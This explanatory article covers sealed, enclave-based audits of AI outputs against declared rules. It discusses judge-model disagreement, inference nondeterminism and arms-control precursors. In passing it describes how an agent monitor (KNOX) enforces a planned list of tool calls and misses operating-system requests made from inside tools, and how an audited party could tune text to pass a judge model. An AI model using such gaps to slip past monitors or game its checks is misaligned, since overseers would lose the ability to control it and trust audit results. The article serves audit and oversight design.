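# Auditing AI outputs against declared rules with sealed, deterministic checkers

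## The audit problem and the parts of a sealed check

An audit of AI outputs against declared rules is an outside check on whether what an AI system wrote or decided met requirements published beforehand. The rules may come from a statute, a contract or the operator's own policy, and they stay fixed once the audit begins. One way to run such an audit is a sealed check, in which a fixed program, the checker, reads the outputs inside hardware that shuts out even the machine's operator. Only the checker's signed answer, the verdict, comes out. The checker is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs and configuration give the same result every time, so a second party can rerun it to see whether the verdict recurs.

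Sealed checks are needed because judging an output requires reading it, and the outputs most worth auditing are often ones that outsiders may not read. A hospital's assistant writes about diagnoses, a bank's about debts, and a defence ministry's about classified matters. Blacking out names is a weak remedy because a reader can often still infer intimate details, such as drug use, from the redacted text (South, 2025, *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*).

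South's thesis also defines privacy, auditability and verifiability. Privacy includes people's control over who sees their information. Auditability lets an outsider understand how a system behaves in use and trace a harm to its source, and it sometimes conflicts with privacy. Verifiability is the ability to confirm a claim about a system, often by technical means, without taking anyone's word for it. A sealed check is an attempt to provide auditability through verifiability while giving up little privacy.

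A sealed check still reveals a little about the content it examines. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) explains that end-to-end encryption, under which only the sender and recipient can read a message, also requires that outsiders learn nothing derived from its content, not even its first letter or whether it contains a given word. By that strict standard, a single "pass" or "fail" is a disclosure, so the parties to a sealed check have to accept some disclosure and agree in advance on how much.

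Lawmakers have begun to ask for outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also calls for outside auditors. The Illinois law prescribes no technical method, but auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and describe their methodology in the report. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, and neither California nor New York, which have otherwise similar laws, requires such an audit.

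Illinois handles confidentiality in the traditional way. The auditor sees unredacted material, but the developer may forbid note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. This is workable for the Illinois audit, which covers a developer's safety framework, transparency reports and internal controls. It is much less suitable for other people's private correspondence, because the auditor still reads it, even without taking notes.

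### One rule and four parties

Suppose an insurer runs an assistant that writes 200,000 replies a month to customers. The assistant has one declared rule, which is that a reply refusing a claim must give the reason and say how to appeal.

The insurer is the audited party, the organisation whose AI outputs are being examined and which holds the records. Those records mention illnesses, operations and household income, and the insurer is responsible for keeping them private. The insurer also worries that an auditor with free access might look beyond the one rule at how the company prices risk or decides which claims to fight, and might report a failure that the insurer knows is a misreading but cannot contest.

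The auditor worries that the insurer could hand over a cleaned-up set of replies or run a more lenient checker than the one they agreed on. The auditor would also rather not store 200,000 letters about strangers' health on its own computers, where a leak would be its fault.

The customers in the records also have interests in the audit, though nobody consults them. A customer whose claim the insurer has refused does not want an auditor to read about her surgery, but she does want someone to notice that the refusal letter didn't tell her how to appeal.

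The last party is the relying party, which acts on the verdict. Here it is the insurance regulator, but elsewhere it could be a corporate customer or a court. The regulator sees neither the replies nor the run of the checker, and it must consider that the auditor may be too close to the insurer, which pays for the audit. The Illinois law addresses that risk by barring financial interests between developer and auditor and by forbidding payment that depends on the result. A sealed check reduces how much the verdict depends on the honesty of the auditor or the insurer.

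### The parts and the seven steps

Four technical terms recur throughout the subject.

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file, computed with a cryptographic hash function. Changing even one comma in the file changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same digest.

A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that secret key and for exactly that message.

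A commitment is a published value that fixes some data without revealing it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, compare it to a sealed document held by a third party. The author can't change the contents, and observers can't see them until the author produces an opening key. A bare digest also fixes data, but it doesn't reliably hide it. If the insurer's letters follow a template and differ only in one of a few thousand diagnosis codes, an outsider can compute the digest of every possible letter and look for the match. One common remedy is to publish *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is the hash function, *m* the record and *r* a long, secret random number. To open the commitment, the insurer reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c*.

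An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a region of a processor that shields the code and data inside it from whoever operates the machine. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the code it has loaded, a process called remote attestation.

With these parts, one month's audit of the insurer goes as follows.

1. Declare the rules. The insurer publishes the refusal rule and the checker that will apply it, along with a digest of each, so that nobody can quietly substitute another wording later.
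2. Commit to the records. When the month ends, the insurer publishes a commitment to the full set of replies. From then on it cannot edit or drop an awkward letter without breaking the match.
3. Load the checker. The insurer starts the checker in an enclave, and the auditor compares the digest in the processor's signed statement with the published one.
4. Judge. The insurer sends in the replies under encryption, scrambled so that only the enclave can read them. The checker confirms that they match the commitment, then takes each reply in turn. Does it refuse a claim? If so, does it give the reason and the route of appeal? For questions that ordinary code can't settle, the checker may include a judge model, a language model that decides whether a record breaks the rule.
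5. Sign. The enclave signs the verdict together with the digests of the rule and the checker and the commitment to the replies, so that nobody can pass off one month's result as another's.
6. Release the verdict. Only the signed answer leaves the enclave, for example "fail, 140 replies". The auditor and the regulator never see a letter.
7. Recompute. A second party runs the same checker on the same replies, in another enclave if it has no right to read them, and compares the two verdicts. A mismatch points to a difference in the inputs or the set-up, though language models can also vary between runs for duller technical reasons.

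The procedure addresses some of the parties' fears better than others. The signed statement about the loaded code addresses the fear of a gentler checker, and the narrow verdict protects the customers. The commitment only partly meets the auditor's need, because the insurer could have removed the bad letters before committing to the rest. Recomputation does not help an insurer that complains that the checker misreads its letters, because a deterministic program repeats its mistakes exactly, and two matching verdicts can both be wrong.

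### Testing a model on private questions

The same machinery can be used for a related task that is easily confused with the insurer's audit. An auditor may want to put a fixed set of test questions to the model itself, rather than examine replies that a system has already sent to real people. This task involves two secrets, because the developer will not hand over the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the auditor will not hand over the questions, which the developer could use to train the model to pass.

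Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for this case in *Attestable Audits*. The auditor first agrees on the test code and questions with a regulator. An enclave then starts from a published software image, generates a new key pair, and attests to the image and the public key together, so both sides can tell that the key belongs to the enclave they expect. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor the encrypted code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents either side's code from tampering with the rest of the enclave, and produces one aggregate score. A signed statement ties that score to digests of the model, the test code and the questions, and goes into a public log. A member of the public who later uses the model through another enclave can get proof that the answer came from a model with that score.

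Their prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. Because these enclaves have no access to a graphics card, the team had to compress the model and run it on ordinary processor cores. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a graphics card. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 a second at $0.12 on the graphics card.

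If the insurer's replies averaged 300 tokens, and a judge model of the same size read them at the prototype's speed, one such machine would need about a year and about $3,500 to check one month of replies. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with enclave support to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times the ordinary cost, but they did not build a GPU version.

The two tasks also differ in what a dishonest party would try. In a test, the developer might submit one model and deploy another, so the prototype carries the model's digest through to the public's later conversations. With stored replies, the assistant is known to have been in use, but the insurer might have withheld or altered some of the replies. A good test score is also weak evidence that last month's refusals told customers how to appeal.

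### Two precursors

Both halves of the idea, checking decisions without publishing them and showing an inspector only the answer, are older than language models.

In a 2017 *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* article, Kroll and colleagues considered computer systems that grant visas or pick taxpayers for audit. They wanted procedural regularity, their term for assurance that an authority applied one announced set of rules consistently in every case. Under their scheme, the authority publishes linked commitments to its decision policy, the data in a particular case, and the outcome. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the policy applied to those data gives that outcome but reveals nothing else about any of the three. The public can check the resulting log without seeing the policy or anyone's file, and a court can later order the authority to open the commitments.

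Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that commitments have limits when used alone. An authority can publish a commitment that it is unable to open, or destroy the opening key. Observers will then know that it misbehaved, but not how. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer might presume the worst, as American courts may when a litigant destroys electronic evidence. They also grant that procedural regularity does not make a policy good. In reply, Kim (2017) argued more forcefully in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. The objection also applies to the insurer, which could give every refused customer a reason and a route of appeal while still refusing the wrong people.

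The other precursor comes from nuclear arms control. An inspector wants to confirm that a container holds weapons plutonium, but the radiation readings that would show it are classified. Weapons laboratories therefore developed the information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures between the detector and the display. According to MacArthur (2000), in *Information Barriers*, it must keep the classified data in and give confidence that the display results from the measurement and isn't, for example, a lamp that always shows green. These requirements conflict, because a box that nobody may open is hard to trust. MacArthur's solution was to build the system from simple modules and give it an open mode for inspection, with a circuit to ensure that no classified data are present when the doors open.

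Sandia National Laboratories built such a device and tested it in 1999 at Pantex, an American nuclear weapons plant. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) describes the device, which closely resembles a sealed check. The declared rules required the plutonium to exceed a stated mass and its mix of isotopes to be consistent with weapons-grade material. One processor analysed the classified spectrum, and a separate one ran a handset that showed "yes", "no" or "failure", so that a failed measurement would not be mistaken for a "no". The inspector could read all the source code. To confirm that the device was running that code, the inspector typed in a key, which the device used to compute a digest of its own software. This digest had to match the one from an identical processor whose software was known to be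 correct.

The Sandia inspector had one advantage over the insurer's auditor. The processor sat in a sealed case, which the inspector could scan in about ten minutes with an eddy-current probe. The probe could reveal holes that someone had drilled and filled, even where the eye would miss them. Nobody can examine the inside of a modern processor that way during an audit, so the auditor relies on the manufacturer's signature. Even with purpose-built equipment, persuading the inspector has proved difficult. In a later project to fit information barriers to commercial instruments, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues still considered the central problem of warhead verification to be building a barrier that both protects the host's secrets and lets an inspector authenticate it.

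Seager also records a limitation of the measurement itself. The device estimated a minimum mass, and the real mass could be well above it, so the declared threshold might have to be set well below the amount of plutonium actually present. A "yes" then confirmed a weaker claim than the inspectors might have wanted. Their rule at least concerned a quantity in grams, but whether a letter "gives the reason" for refusing a claim is a matter of interpretation, so the insurer and the auditor have to agree on what counts before any checker can return a verdict.

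## Turning declared rules into a checker

Before a program can apply the insurer's rule on refusal letters, the insurer and the auditor have to agree on which replies count as refusals, what counts as a reason, and whether a telephone number for "any questions" is a route of appeal. They can write those decisions into ordinary code, a formal policy that works on facts established elsewhere, or the prompt of a judge model, and each option introduces different errors.

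### The insurer's rule as code, policy and prompt

Ordinary code suits records that already have fields. If the insurer stores every reply with a decision, a reason code and a list of the standard paragraphs it contains, the rule takes one line:

`fail if decision = "refused" and (reason_code is empty or appeal_paragraph is absent)`

Anyone can read this line, it takes very little compute to run on 200,000 replies, and it finds every recorded refusal that lacks the appeal paragraph. It misses problems when the fields don't match the reply. The assistant may have logged a refusal as "closed", and a filled-in reason code doesn't prove that the letter told the customer the reason. Searching the text for "refused" wouldn't solve this, because "we are unable to make a payment on this occasion" refuses a claim without using the word. A longer list of phrases would catch that letter but might also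 flag "we have not refused your claim, but we need one more form".

A formal policy states the rule, for example that a reply refusing a claim must include a reason and an appeal route, and other systems report whether each condition holds. If the payments ledger shows that the insurer closed a £2,000 claim and paid nothing, the policy treats the reply as a refusal, whatever its wording. If the insurer paid £400, the policy's author has to decide whether a part-payment is a refusal and write that decision into the policy, where everyone can inspect it. But no ledger records whether the reply gave a reason, so a person or a program still has to read it.

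A judge model can do that reading. Its fixed prompt contains the rule, some definitions and perhaps a few worked examples, and requires an answer in a set form. A competent model should recognise "unable to make a payment" as a refusal. It is less reliable on "your claim falls outside the terms of your policy", which could give a reason or merely repeat the refusal. Another model, or the same one with a reworded prompt, might classify that letter differently.

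The insurer could combine all three, taking refusals from the ledger, checking the appeal paragraph with code, and leaving only the adequacy of the reason to a judge model. Someone then has to divide the rule among them, and language models seem poor at this. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examined how a panel of models sorted requirements into those an automatic verifier can check and those that need judgement. Fuller instructions, with a decision procedure and worked examples, reduced the share of contested requirements by 30.9 percentage points for the EU AI Act and by 19.6 points for the rules of FINRA, which oversees American brokers. The share stayed at 33% for operating rules for AI agents. Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness. Replacing the eight worked examples with eight equally correct ones partly changed which requirements the panel settled, and raised its accuracy from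 57.7% to 75.9%. A person who knows the rule should divide it and publish the division.

### SOCpilot and the case for plain rules

Security teams have faced the same choice. After an attack on a company, its analysts may ask a language model to draft a response plan. The plan can look sensible and still break the company's own rules, for example by restoring a machine before anyone has preserved the evidence on it. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) built a checker for such plans in *SOCpilot* and considered three designs.

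The simplest option was to put the policy in the drafting model's prompt and rely on the model to follow it. This needs no separate checker, but it leaves no repeatable audit trail, and the result may change whenever the provider updates the model. A judge model would give a structured verdict, but the team objected that it adds a second non-deterministic decision, which makes runs hard to compare and the verdict hard to audit. They chose a rule engine that runs outside any model, gives the same result for the same plan, and records every violation by type.

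The engine handles three kinds of rule: an action must appear when the incident data match a stated pattern, one action must come before another, or an action needs evidence of approval. It also repairs the plan, though an auditor would need only the record of violations. If the plan is only "restore host", the engine inserts evidence collection before it and records an ordering violation. It then removes the restoration for lack of approval and records that too.

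The test used 200 closed incidents from one anonymised security centre in the financial sector. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each drafted two plans per incident, one with the policy text in the prompt and one without, for a total of 800 plans. With the policy text, the share of plans that broke a rule fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The engine removed 466 unapproved actions, 431 of them restorations, without removing any step that the human analysts had taken in the same incident.

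The jump for Claude is good evidence against trusting a prompt to enforce a policy. The 466 removals are weaker evidence for the engine, since its authors programmed it to remove unapproved actions. Nothing in the data or the plans triggered any rules except the approval rules. The engine also counted an action as a violation whenever the released data showed no approval, even though one might exist in the company's private logs. The analysts' own record of no violations in 200 incidents is not a fair comparison, because the researchers took the approvals for the analysts' actions from their conversion table, not from approval logs.

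The engine's input was also simpler than the insurer's checker would receive. The models had to answer with identifiers from a list of five actions, so the engine had no prose to interpret. The analysts' records did need interpreting, and the team matched 1,147 task descriptions to the same list by keyword. A single keyword decided the match in 579 cases. The insurer would have to convert its letters into fields in a similar way, and a deterministic engine would carry any conversion error into the verdict.

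### Facts signed by outsiders

One remedy for unreliable fields is to take the facts from someone with no stake in the result. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that take consequential actions, and calls it institutional attestation. The proposal is modelled on how societies already regulate doctors. A controlled drug requires a verified patient record, an interaction check and a valid licence, each confirmed by a separate body, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning.

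In the proposal, an agent that wants to act first declares its intent to a central hub and receives a random identifier. It then visits the outside sources, each of which checks one condition and signs the result together with the identifier and an expiry time. The agent can carry these signed statements but cannot forge them. The hub confirms that the signatures are valid and that every required statement is present, unexpired and tied to this request. It then evaluates a policy written in Cedar, a language for access rules, and refuses the action unless the policy permits it.

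The example policy for releasing software requires passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, approval from two reviewers, no unresolved review comments, and a scan that found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. Every term is a number or a yes-or-no fact, so anyone holding the signed statements can evaluate the policy again and get the same decision.

The insurer's rule fits this scheme only in part. The insurer's bank could sign a statement that it paid nothing on a claim. That would expose a refusal the insurer had logged as "closed", but it might also flag claims that are still open. The regulator could sign the current address for appeals, so a letter with an old address would fail. No outside institution knows whether the letter gave the customer a reason, so a reader still has to check that half of the rule.

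Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. A valid signature shows who made a statement but doesn't prove it true, and if a source's key is stolen, every condition that depends on that source becomes unreliable. A fact can change between the check and the action, though a short expiry time narrows the gap. The policy may also express the wrong rule. The proposal comes with a proof-of-concept program but no measurements, so its overhead and error rate in daily use are unknown.

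### A judge model beside an exact list

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) combines exact rules with a judge model. The system runs an AI agent inside an enclave so that regulators can check its behaviour before release. A planning model reads the user's request and lists, in order, the tool calls the task should need. A monitor then compares the digest of each call the agent proposes with that of the next call on the list, and blocks any call that differs in tool, parameters or position.

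Privacy law doesn't reduce to such a list, so a judge model decides whether a disclosure complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or HIPAA, the American law on health records. The monitor first breaks the disclosure into five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms of the transfer. A hospital's agent that sends a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment falls under one provision of HIPAA. If the recipient is instead a marketing firm, a different provision applies and the answer changes. The judge outputs "compliant", "non-compliant" or "not applicable", and a person has to check the "not applicable" cases.

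In tests with agents built on three different models, the exact comparison made no mistakes. The judge, a small model called Qwen3.5-9B, did make some:

| Model running the agent | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The difference favours exact rules, but the perfect score shows only that the monitor held the agent to the plan, which a language model wrote. The monitor also can check only what passes through it. When the researchers included operating-system requests made from inside a tool, the monitor alone stopped 74% of the violations, and stopping the rest required restrictions in the operating system.

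The judge's scores may overstate its accuracy. The researchers constructed 75 lawful and 75 unlawful cases that differed only in whether the recipient was permitted and consent was given, and they scored only those in which the agent sent the data. Real disputes over consent are seldom so clear-cut. A judge that wrongly flags 4% of proper refusal letters would also produce 800 false alarms for every 20,000 such letters, which is one reason an audit needs a way to contest a verdict.

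Duddu and colleagues accept that they can measure their judge's accuracy but not prove it. They suggest that regulators test the judge separately on representative disclosures, and that later versions use several judges or formally verified checks.

### How often judges agree

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different judges reach the same verdicts from the same written rules, in which case the choice of judge would matter little. The rules were OpenAI's model spec, which the company publishes to set out how its models should behave. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, gave the full document and 5,000 responses from OpenAI models to three judges: Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge had to mark each response compliant, non-compliant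 or ambiguous.

Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, and Fleiss' kappa corrects for it:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*, the average agreement between pairs of judges, is 0.72, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Because the judges flagged about 40% of responses overall, *P*ₑ is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Kappa is therefore about 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

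The researchers read the disputed cases and found that most came from different interpretations, not oversights. In one, a user asked for a bank's loan-assessment formula and received a simplified teaching example. Claude accepted the answer because it was plainly educational, while o3 rejected it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. No judge was consistently stricter than the others. The team wrote the scenarios to force a choice between two values, so judges would probably disagree less often about the insurer's letters. All three judge models have since been superseded.

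Newer models still disagree. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small commercial models judge records of AI agents at work against the same safety policy, and pairs of judges agreed on between 63% and 88% of the records. They mainly tested whether a judge would keep its verdict when the policy's wording changed but its meaning didn't. A model rewrote the policy by rearranging its sentences, swapping synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. The team used a rewrite only if three people agreed that it preserved the meaning.

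The team ran each original prompt three times to measure how often verdicts changed between identical runs, then subtracted that rate from the rate of changes under rewording. As a control, they also replaced a strict policy with a deliberately lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

| Judge | Change between identical runs | Extra change under equivalent wording | Change under a lenient policy |
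|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions caused the most extra changes, 9.1% for DeepSeek. In Weng and colleagues' results, judges responded much more strongly to the lenient policy than to cosmetic changes, and almost always in the expected direction, although the paper concludes that they react to cosmetic and real changes with comparable strength. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model that they added as a check, showed no sensitivity to wording beyond its background rate of 6.3%. A stronger judge may therefore solve much of the wording problem, though the background changes would remain, and one model and one short policy are weak evidence for this.

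The number of rules in the prompt matters too. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that judge models' verdicts on a whole set of rules are inconsistent with their verdicts on the same rules applied one at a time. Changing the prompt, training the models further and amending the rules each reduced the inconsistency, but none removed it.

Better agreement would still leave the problem of ambiguous words. Supporters of using language models to interpret legal texts argue that a model approximates the reading most people would give, and leaves judges less room to pick a dictionary that suits them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) replies that this assumes there is one correct answer. Its example is the American judge who asked a model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", which can refer to the look of a garden or to its upkeep. A court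 would normally compare the possible meanings and justify its choice. A checker that returns only "fail, 140 replies" applies one meaning of "reason" without showing which.

### What to publish with the rule

The insurer and the auditor should make that choice in the rule, before the audit. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) treats a rule as ambiguous to the extent that people with different interests disagree about whether concrete cases comply, and it uses a model to write short scenarios that satisfy one version of a rule but break another. To find unclear wording, the insurer and the auditor could generate letters in the same way and ask claims staff, lawyers and customers which ones comply. If these readers disagree over "outside the terms of your policy", the rule needs a sentence saying whether the letter must name the term.

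Several other choices can change a verdict, so the insurer has to fix them in advance and publish them with the rule:

- The exact wording and its version, including the order of the exceptions. The version label should stay out of the judge's prompt, because Weng and colleagues found that irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts.
- The source of each fact, such as the ledger that identifies refusals, and the method for turning text into fields.
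- The whole prompt, with its definitions and worked examples, and whether the judge sees one rule at a time or all of them.
- The exact model and its settings, how many times it judges each letter, and how the checker reads its answer. Gemini 3 Flash often returned answers that the program of Weng and colleagues couldn't read. Counting those as changed verdicts raised its figure for equivalent wording from 7.6% to 26.6%.
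- The thresholds, both for one letter and for the month. With several judges, this includes how their votes combine. In the scenarios that most divided OpenAI's models, Zhang and colleagues found that all five models broke the spec 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough.
- The treatment of unclear cases.

The last item is hard to handle in a sealed check. Zhang and colleagues grouped ambiguous responses with the failures, and SOCpilot treats missing evidence of approval as a violation. Both conventions are simple, but they penalise an organisation for gaps in the rule or the data. SOCpilot can also defer such actions to a person, and KNOX leaves its "not applicable" cases to manual checking. In the insurer's audit, that person would have to read the private letters the enclave is meant to protect. The insurer's own staff may read them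 but are not independent. A reasonable compromise is to release the number of unclear letters separately and agree beforehand how many are acceptable.

The verdict should also state how many replies each rule applied to. SOCpilot's rule on mandatory containment produced no violations because no incident in the data required containment, and a bare "pass" would not have shown that.

### Should part of the rubric stay secret?

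If everything about a checker is published, people can tailor their writing to pass it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, raises this problem for public funding agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals. Applicants who knew the scoring rubric and the model's tendencies could tailor their proposals to both, and the scores would then measure how well they had done so more than scientific merit.

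The proposed solution keeps the model, the rubric and the prompt private but publishes a signed list of their digests when the agency adopts its policy. An enclave scores each proposal and signs a record of what it loaded. An unsuccessful applicant or an appeals board can compare that record with the list to confirm that the agency used the approved rubric and did not alter the score afterwards. This secrecy is never complete, because applicants can still learn something from seeing which proposals win.

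The insurer's case differs because the party likely to game the checker is the one being audited. If the insurer had the judge model and its prompt, it could test draft letters until they passed. This would do no harm for the appeal paragraph requirement, because a letter can pass only by including the paragraph. For the requirement to give a reason, however, the insurer might discover that the judge accepts "following a careful review of your policy" and put that phrase in every refusal. Secrecy is therefore most useful when the checker only loosely approximates the rule, and almost useless when it matches the rule exactly. Secrecy would also change the procedure, because the auditor would have to supply the prompt to the enclave in encrypted form, much as the auditor supplied secret test questions in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues.

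Hiding the rubric makes the audit less accountable. A digest proves that the rubric stayed the same, but not that it was reasonable, and Bicakci acknowledges that a flawed rubric applied consistently would pass every check. The experiments on wording make this more serious, because the position of an exception or the choice of worked examples can change verdicts, and outsiders can't criticise choices they can't see. An insurer that fails under a hidden prompt doesn't know what to correct, and a customer whose letter passed can't argue that the test misread the rule.

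The declared rule must be public, or the audit is no longer against declared rules. So must the definitions and thresholds, because they determine what the insurer has to do. Only the judge's prompt and worked examples could be kept secret, and they need not be secret permanently. The auditor could commit to them before the audit and let a court or appeals body open the commitment in a dispute, as Kroll and colleagues proposed for government decision policies. The auditor could also publish each prompt once a new one replaces it.

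Someone must also keep the list of approved digests. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency that uses the rubric also keeps the list, and would prefer that a regulator or another independent body keep it. In the insurer's audit, a company that controlled the list could approve a more lenient prompt, and every later signature would still match.

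## Recomputing the same verdict

A second party that reruns the insurer's checker has to decide what counts as the same answer. The loosest standard is the same verdict on each letter. Matching totals aren't enough, because two runs can both report 140 failures and disagree about which letters failed. A stricter standard is the same text, which requires the judge model to write the same words both times, including any reasoning before its verdict. The strictest standard is the same bits, which requires every number computed during the run to be identical, though two runs can differ in millions of those numbers and still produce the same text.

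Ordinary code, such as the one-line test for an appeal paragraph, meets all three standards on almost any computer, but judge models often don't meet even the loosest. At the rate Weng and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4-mini, about 1,360 of 20,000 refusal letters would get a different verdict if the model judged them again.

### Why two runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so every run of the same prompt should produce the same text. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and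 the most common one appeared 78 times.

The differences start with rounding. A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

Many models store their numbers in BF16, a format with 16 bits per number. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring BF16 values lie 0.03125 apart, so the format includes 4.5 and 4.53125 but nothing between them. Suppose the judge's score for "pass" is the sum of 4.5 and two contributions of 0.012:

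- (4.5 + 0.012) + 0.012 gives 4.5, because 4.512 rounds down to 4.5 both times.
- 4.5 + (0.012 + 0.012) gives 4.53125, because 4.524 is past the halfway point and rounds up.

If "fail" scores 4.5, the judge passes the letter under the second order of addition. Under the first, the two answers tie, and the software applies an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the token that comes first in its vocabulary, which may be "fail". If rounding also moved the score for "fail" up one step, "fail" would have the higher score.

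Real chips usually keep the running total in a more precise format and round to BF16 when they store the result. This makes the effect rarer, but a total near halfway between two BF16 values can still round either way, and later layers use the rounded value.

A judge that writes out its reasoning has many more places where a near-tie can occur. The 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Even a harmless difference like this can alter everything after it, because a model generates each word based on the ones before it.

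In one run, the judge might pass the letter that says "your claim falls outside the terms of your policy" after writing "The letter says the claim is not covered, which is a reason". If "says" and "only" are nearly tied as the next word and another run picks "only", the judge might write "The letter only repeats the refusal" and fail the letter. By the end of each run, "pass" and "fail" may have very different scores, so a wide final margin doesn't prove that the verdict is stable.

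### What changes the order of addition

A graphics chip can do thousands of calculations at once and still give the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab showed this by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip and getting identical bits each time. The common explanation that results vary because the chip adds them up in whatever order they arrive is therefore mostly wrong. An operation called an atomic add does combine results in order of arrival, but running a language model doesn't require it.

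The usual cause is batch size. A server processes several requests together as a batch, and its kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics chip, divide up the sums according to batch size. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can do a whole sum, but in a small one, a kernel may split a long sum across several cores to keep them busy and then combine the parts. The order of addition for the same letter can therefore change with how busy the server is.

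LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) measured how batching affects outputs in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. In the worst case, 50 trials under varying batch conditions produced 18 different outputs. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also confirmed batch dependence in released kernels of several families.

Results can also change with the software version and chip type. A new version of a maths library may select a different kernel for the same multiplication, and each generation of chip adds products in groupings built into its hardware.

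Unlike the operator of a public chatbot, the insurer has all 200,000 letters before the checker starts and no outside requests can arrive during the run, so it can put the letters into fixed batches. It still has to control the scheduling, because many programs start a new letter as soon as another finishes, and small differences in timing could then change which letters are batched together.

### Cankaya's bit-exact study

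A second party with enough information about the original run can reproduce its results bit for bit. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this with two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without modifying them or turning on the settings that force repeatable results but slow the programs down. The study is intended for a harder task than the insurer's audit. Rival states that agree to restrain AI development would need to check each other's computing, and a state could cheat by passing off hidden work as rounding noise.

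Cankaya ran models on rented NVIDIA chips, usually with texts of about 10,000 tokens, and compared their internal numbers between runs, or their token probabilities where vLLM exposed nothing else. To compare the writing stage, Cankaya fed both runs the same tokens so that an early difference in wording couldn't affect the rest. Cankaya then measured the distance between the two sets of numbers, which is zero only if every number matches.

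The study held these conditions fixed:

- the exact model of chip
- the software, including NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit, the PyTorch library, the program running the model, and the code for attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones)
- the format of the model's weights, including any quantisation (compression into fewer bits), and the kernel that handles it
- the number of chips sharing the work within each layer
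- the batch size.

Within those conditions the distance was exactly zero, apart from some quantised models. In one test, seven types of chip each processed the same prompt ten times at three batch sizes, and every chip reproduced its own numbers exactly. Different A100s also matched each other, as did the H100 and the H200. The A100 did not match the H100 or the A40, even though the A100 and A40 both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. An audit record therefore has to name the exact chip.

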